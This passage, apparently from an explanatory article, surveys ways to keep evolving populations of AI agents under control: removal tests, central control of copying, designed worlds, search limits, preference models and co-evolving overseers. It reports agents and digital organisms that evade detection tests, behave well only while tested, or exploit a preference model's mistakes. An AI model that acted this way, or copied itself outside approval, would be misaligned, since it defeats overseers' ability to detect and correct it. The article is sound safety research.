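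The hard-to-catch carriers had no advantage over ordinary ones until the overseers began deleting agents. This explains why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control to select most strongly for escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares the process to the way bacteria and pests become resistant to antibiotics and pesticides. Boudry accepts the general point, noting in Quillette that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

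But imperfect control can still succeed. A variant that the test catches 20% of the time has a factor of 0.96, so it disappears from the population even as it makes up a growing share of carriers. Only variants caught less than 16.7% of the time can spread. Even the variant in the table would decline if evading the test reduced its copying rate by more than about 7%.

A second test could also be enough. If two tests each catch the variant 10% of the time and fail for unrelated reasons, together they catch it 19% of the time. This lowers the variant's factor to 0.97, so it declines. Overseers may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of test than from improving one that already works well on ordinary carriers. But if both tests rely on the agents' written reasoning, an agent that writes little might evade both.

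### Central control of copying

Beyond efficient removal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems kept under centralised human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this is their main recommendation and that the control "needs to be absolute and complete".

The removal calculation helps to explain this demand. An overseer who deletes agents after they have copied themselves is always trying to keep up. If no agent can be copied without approval, the people who give approval decide whether carriers have any advantage at all. A small gap in this control could matter a great deal, because an unapproved copy made outside the system would escape removal and its descendants would keep the full 20% advantage.

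Even with central control, the controller would have to decide which agents to copy. If it approved the best performers, any undesigned goal that improved performance would still spread. A single controller might also use the same tests everywhere, so an agent that could pass them would face no other check. Complete control is unrealistic for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

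To decide which systems need such controls, Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. They mention that regulators might then control replication, heredity and selection.

Where overseers can't control copying, it could help to control what the copies inherit. For example, a company could let assistants copy themselves but reset some of the copies to the original instructions and an empty memory. While a trait is rare, resetting a copy of an assistant that has it limits the trait's spread almost as much as deleting the copy. If an acquired habit gave assistants a 20% copying advantage, resetting more than 16.7% of their copies would make the habit decline, and no customer would lose an assistant. Resetting would not remove a goal stored in the underlying model, because it leaves the model unchanged.

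Ofria's organisms provide a small-scale test of removal, but central control of AI copying remains a policy proposal.

### Worlds in which cooperation pays

Overseers can also influence goals by changing what succeeds in the agents' world, without judging individual agents. In the experiment by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, parents fed their children more in runs where food from a parent made a bigger difference to a child's survival. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest looking for such effects by running an open-ended system with many combinations of environments and selection pressures. They point to earlier artificial-life research on morality for hints about which conditions produce cooperative and friendly behaviour.

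One such condition is that agents expect to meet again. Suppose helping costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$, and that after each meeting the same two agents meet again with probability $w$. They have $1/(1-w)$ meetings on average. Two agents that help each other every time gain $b-c$ per meeting. An agent that never helps receives $b$ once, after which its partner stops helping. Helping pays better if

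$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b, \quad\text{which means}\quad w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If helping takes 2 units from the helper and gives the recipient 5, agents do better by cooperating when the chance that they will meet again is above 40%. A designer can raise that chance by keeping agents in small, stable groups instead of pairing strangers from a large population.

Cooperation of this kind may be only an instrumental strategy. To find out, the designer could tell the agents that a meeting is their last. Those that helped only to receive help later would have no reason to continue. This matters if the agents will later work mostly with people they meet once. An evolved reward for helping might be more likely to keep them helping in that setting, as long as they also learned to pursue it.

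Designers can also try to find suitable conditions automatically. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller that receives an exact description of the desired outcome and sets the incentives for an artificial world. If its incentives reliably produced the right agents, the experiment would show that people can steer such a world. It would not help people specify what they want, because it assumes that someone has already done so.

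The contents of a simulated world matter as much as how it rewards agents. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, observes that researchers who evolve robot controllers usually simulate bare rooms with only walls and the objects needed for the task. A robot in such a room can't break anything valuable, so it can't learn to be careful. He suggests adding fragile objects to these worlds and deep holes to mazes. The CoinRun experiments suggest that small additions might help, since moving the coin in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

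Agents shaped in a simulation may behave differently in the real world. Testing this with physical robots is slow, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in a crude simulator and then testing them in a more accurate one. With POET's walkers, researchers could make the second simulator just by changing some of the physical constants. The method can reveal goals that depend on quirks of the first simulator, but not those that depend on features the two simulators share.

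Some researchers hope that groups of agents will become cooperative without much design. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence that agents will reliably regulate themselves, and that interaction can also amplify failures. Cooperation can also be dangerous. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving machines, argues that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, and that their numbers and cooperation might matter more than their individual abilities, as with ants and wasps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also very good at helping one another. Rewarding agents for helping each other gives them no reason to care about people unless their world includes people or something that represents people's interests.

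### Limiting what the search may try

Even in a safe world, the search may find behaviour that overseers don't want. One way to restrict the search is to set a minimal criterion, a threshold that an agent must reach before it can reproduce. Agents gain nothing by exceeding it. POET uses limits of this kind to keep obstacle courses neither too easy nor too hard, and Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety requirements into similar systems. For example, an agent might be allowed to reproduce only if it stopped whenever someone pressed a button.

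Pushing a safety score to an extreme often produces strange behaviour. A pass mark removes the pressure to do that, but it still selects for passing the test. Ofria's rule was also a pass mark, and some organisms evolved to meet it only while being tested.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that overseers already know to be safe. If $d(x,y)$ measures how different two behaviours are and $K$ is the set of known safe ones, the search could accept a new behaviour $x$ only if

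$$\min_{y\in K} d(x,y) \le \epsilon.$$

The limit's effect depends on whether $K$ can grow. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If overseers never add to $K$, no behaviour can differ from the original ones by more than 0.1, and the search soon runs out of new behaviours to find. If they add every accepted behaviour without examining it, ten steps of 0.1 can lead to a difference of 1. The limit is useful only if someone checks behaviours before adding them, and the search can then go no faster than the checking.

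A complexity budget limits how much may change between one product and the next, which makes changes easier to review and trace. For example, a company might let each generation of assistants add at most 50 lines of code. These additions can still accumulate, and after 200 generations an assistant could have 10,000 new lines. A small change can also have a large effect. In Tierra, flipping one bit was enough to turn an ordinary program into a parasite.

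Lehman discusses a way to make mutations less risky. Some evolutionary methods look for agents whose behaviour tends to survive mutation, or adjust how mutations work so that offspring resemble their parents. Their inventors did not develop them for safety, but a safe parent might have safe offspring more often if mutations rarely changed behaviour much. The same methods would also make a bad goal more stable.

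### Filling some niches and avoiding others

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a search can be creative and still avoid particular discoveries. They base it on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible results into niches, keeps the best result found for each, and alters the kept results to produce new candidates.

In the proposed test, the experimenter lists wanted and unwanted niches. The search must find very good results for every wanted niche without discovering a good result for any unwanted one. The designer can change which niches produce offspring. For example, if a wanted niche contains drones that deliver parcels and an unwanted one contains drones that ram people, the designer might avoid breeding from fast drones that fly at head height. The algorithm could also use related niches as clues about where not to search. In a simpler version, the search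 must discover as many different robot behaviours as possible without testing any that crash into a wall.

To keep a population out of unwanted niches, overseers would need each candidate to avoid them extremely reliably. If each candidate independently has probability $p$ of landing in an unwanted niche, the chance that $n$ candidates all avoid such niches is $(1-p)^n$. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into bins. For a 95% chance that a million candidates all avoid unwanted niches, $p$ could be no higher than about 1 in 20 million.

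It is also hard to recognise a dangerous candidate before trying it. Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe seems to require an accurate model of the world, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or an overseer who steps in to prevent harm. All three depend on extensive knowledge or direct human involvement, so he suspects no search can explore safely without some human oversight.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the niches on the list. Two drones in the same wanted niche might deliver parcels equally well while pursuing different goals. A designer could add niches based on how drones behave in tests that distinguish those goals, but would first have to think of the goals. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the test as a possible benchmark and give no results for it.

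Sheth and colleagues suggest written rules as another limit, with a language model judging whether each new product complies. A rule such as "do not conceal changes from the people responsible" can cover situations that nobody listed in advance. But the model has to recognise violations in behaviour that may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Human judgement and learned preferences

People can also supervise the search as it happens, by choosing which agents to breed, changing the incentives or stopping a dangerous agent. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley (2014) combined human choices with a search for novelty and found that human input made the search more efficient. Researchers have not yet established whether human input also makes the resulting agents safer.

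Human attention is the main constraint. Lehman notes that people who breed programs by hand find the work monotonous and exhausting. Some projects share it among many volunteers, who may not coordinate their choices. Another option is to train a model to predict what people would choose. In a common version, people compare pairs of behaviours, and the model gives each behaviour $A$ a value $u(A)$ so that the probability of someone preferring it to $B$ is

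$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}.$$

If $A$ has a value of 2 and $B$ a value of 1, the model predicts that people will choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Once people have compared a few thousand pairs, the model can rate millions of agents without their help.

Researchers have successfully trained reinforcement-learning agents with preference models, and Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether these models could also guide open-ended evolution. But selection will favour agents that exploit the model's mistakes. Lehman describes a cleaning robot that learns to hide the mess under a rug, which satisfies a person who only glances at the room. If a preference model made the same mistake as that person, such robots would be copied more often and would spread. An open-ended system also keeps producing behaviour unlike any that people have compared, and the model's predictions are least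 reliable for such behaviour.

People can reduce this problem by checking the candidates for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Lehman points to existing methods that use a quick estimate for most candidates and choose a few for a slower, accurate evaluation. These methods miss errors in high-confidence predictions, so people should also check some candidates at random.

Overseers may want to block dangerous actions as well as punish them, because an agent that learns from penalties has to break a vase before it can learn not to break vases. In research that Lehman cites, a person watched an agent learn and blocked its unsafe actions, and a model learned from those decisions to do the blocking. However, blocking an agent's actions may leave its goals unchanged.

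### Overseers that evolve with the population

Because the agents keep changing, Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that change with them. These would be specialised AI systems, possibly open-ended themselves, that learn to assess new kinds of products and adjust how much uncertainty they tolerate. Some could also simulate where a population might go next, so people could step in before it got there. This resembles hide-and-seek, where each side's progress gave the other a new problem.

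The overseers would have to adapt before a new variant becomes common. The hard-to-catch variant in the removal example doubles about every nine generations. If the overseers learn to recognise it within that time, it will at most double before it starts to decline. But if carriers copied twice as fast as other agents, a variant that the test caught 10% of the time would grow by a factor of 1.8 per generation and become almost 200 times as common in nine generations. Slowing copying would give the overseers more time, even if their skill did not improve.

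The proposal leaves open how the overseers would be selected. If the ones that flagged the most agents survived, overseers would evolve to flag harmless agents. If false alarms counted heavily against them, they might evolve to flag very few agents. People could plant agents with known bad goals and score the overseers on those, but the overseers might learn to recognise only planted agents. The overseers could also acquire undesigned goals of their own, so people would need to test them separately.

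In some self-play systems, one language model attacks and another learns to refuse, which shows that AI systems can train each other on safety tasks. Both models train on a known kind of harm. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve alongside an open-ended population as a research direction, but report no experiment testing them.

### Open-ended search as a way to find failures

The creativity that makes open-ended systems hard to control can also help people test other systems. Conventional testers usually check for failures they can think of, but a search for variety may find ones that nobody expected. Lehman cites a 2015 experiment in which a single evolutionary run produced varied images that reliably fooled an image-recognition network. In 2010, researchers used evolutionary methods, including novelty search, to look for hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and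 a car's door locks.

The same approach could reveal mistaken goals. A search that rewarded CoinRun levels for making an agent miss the coin might soon have moved the coin away from the end. Lehman suggests that obstacle courses from POET could similarly serve as tests for fixed agents. The CoinRun search could only vary what its designer allowed, so it would have missed the problem if the level generator could not move the coin.

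Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make AI systems more robust, and recommend using them to attack both ordinary models and AI agents. They add that the dangers of open-ended systems themselves still need study. A search for failures is easier to contain because it produces test cases that people can keep in a simulator.

Usefulness and safety may also go together. By the definition based on novelty and learnability, a system is open-ended for people only while they can learn from what it produces. A system they could no longer learn from would probably be of little use to them. Designers therefore have a practical reason to build systems that explain their discoveries and respond to guidance. However, people may learn to predict what a system produces without learning its agents' goals, as the ordinary CoinRun levels showed.

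### Which methods researchers have tried

The methods with experimental support mostly come from work on small simulations or single agents, and often had a purpose other than safety.

| Method | Tried on agents or other AI systems | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing parents | Selecting language-model agents for profit in a simulated market | Breeding AI agents for obedience |
| Removing carriers | Deleting digital organisms that copied too fast | Central control of AI reproduction |
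| Designing the world | Moving the coin in training; making parents' food more valuable to children | Searching for conditions that produce friendly agents; adding fragile objects |
| Limiting the search | Keeping obstacle courses within a range of difficulty | Safe neighbourhoods, complexity budgets, and filling only wanted niches |
| Supervising the run | Human choices in a novelty search; learned preferences and blocked actions for individual agents | Learned preferences for open-ended populations; overseers that evolve alongside them |
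| Searching for failures | Evolving images that fool a network | Using POET's courses as a test suite |

Whether developers adopt these methods will depend partly on how much speed and novelty they must give up. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems face an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, so that improving any two makes the third worse. They point to OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities.

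OpenClaw grew faster than the safety work on it, but this does not show that a trade-off between growth and safety is unavoidable. Checking every new behaviour would slow a search, but moving a coin in 2% of training levels takes almost no extra work, and Woolley and Stanley's search became more efficient when people guided it. Experiments that measured speed, variety and safety in the same population would show which methods slow the search or reduce variety, and which ones developers could adopt immediately.
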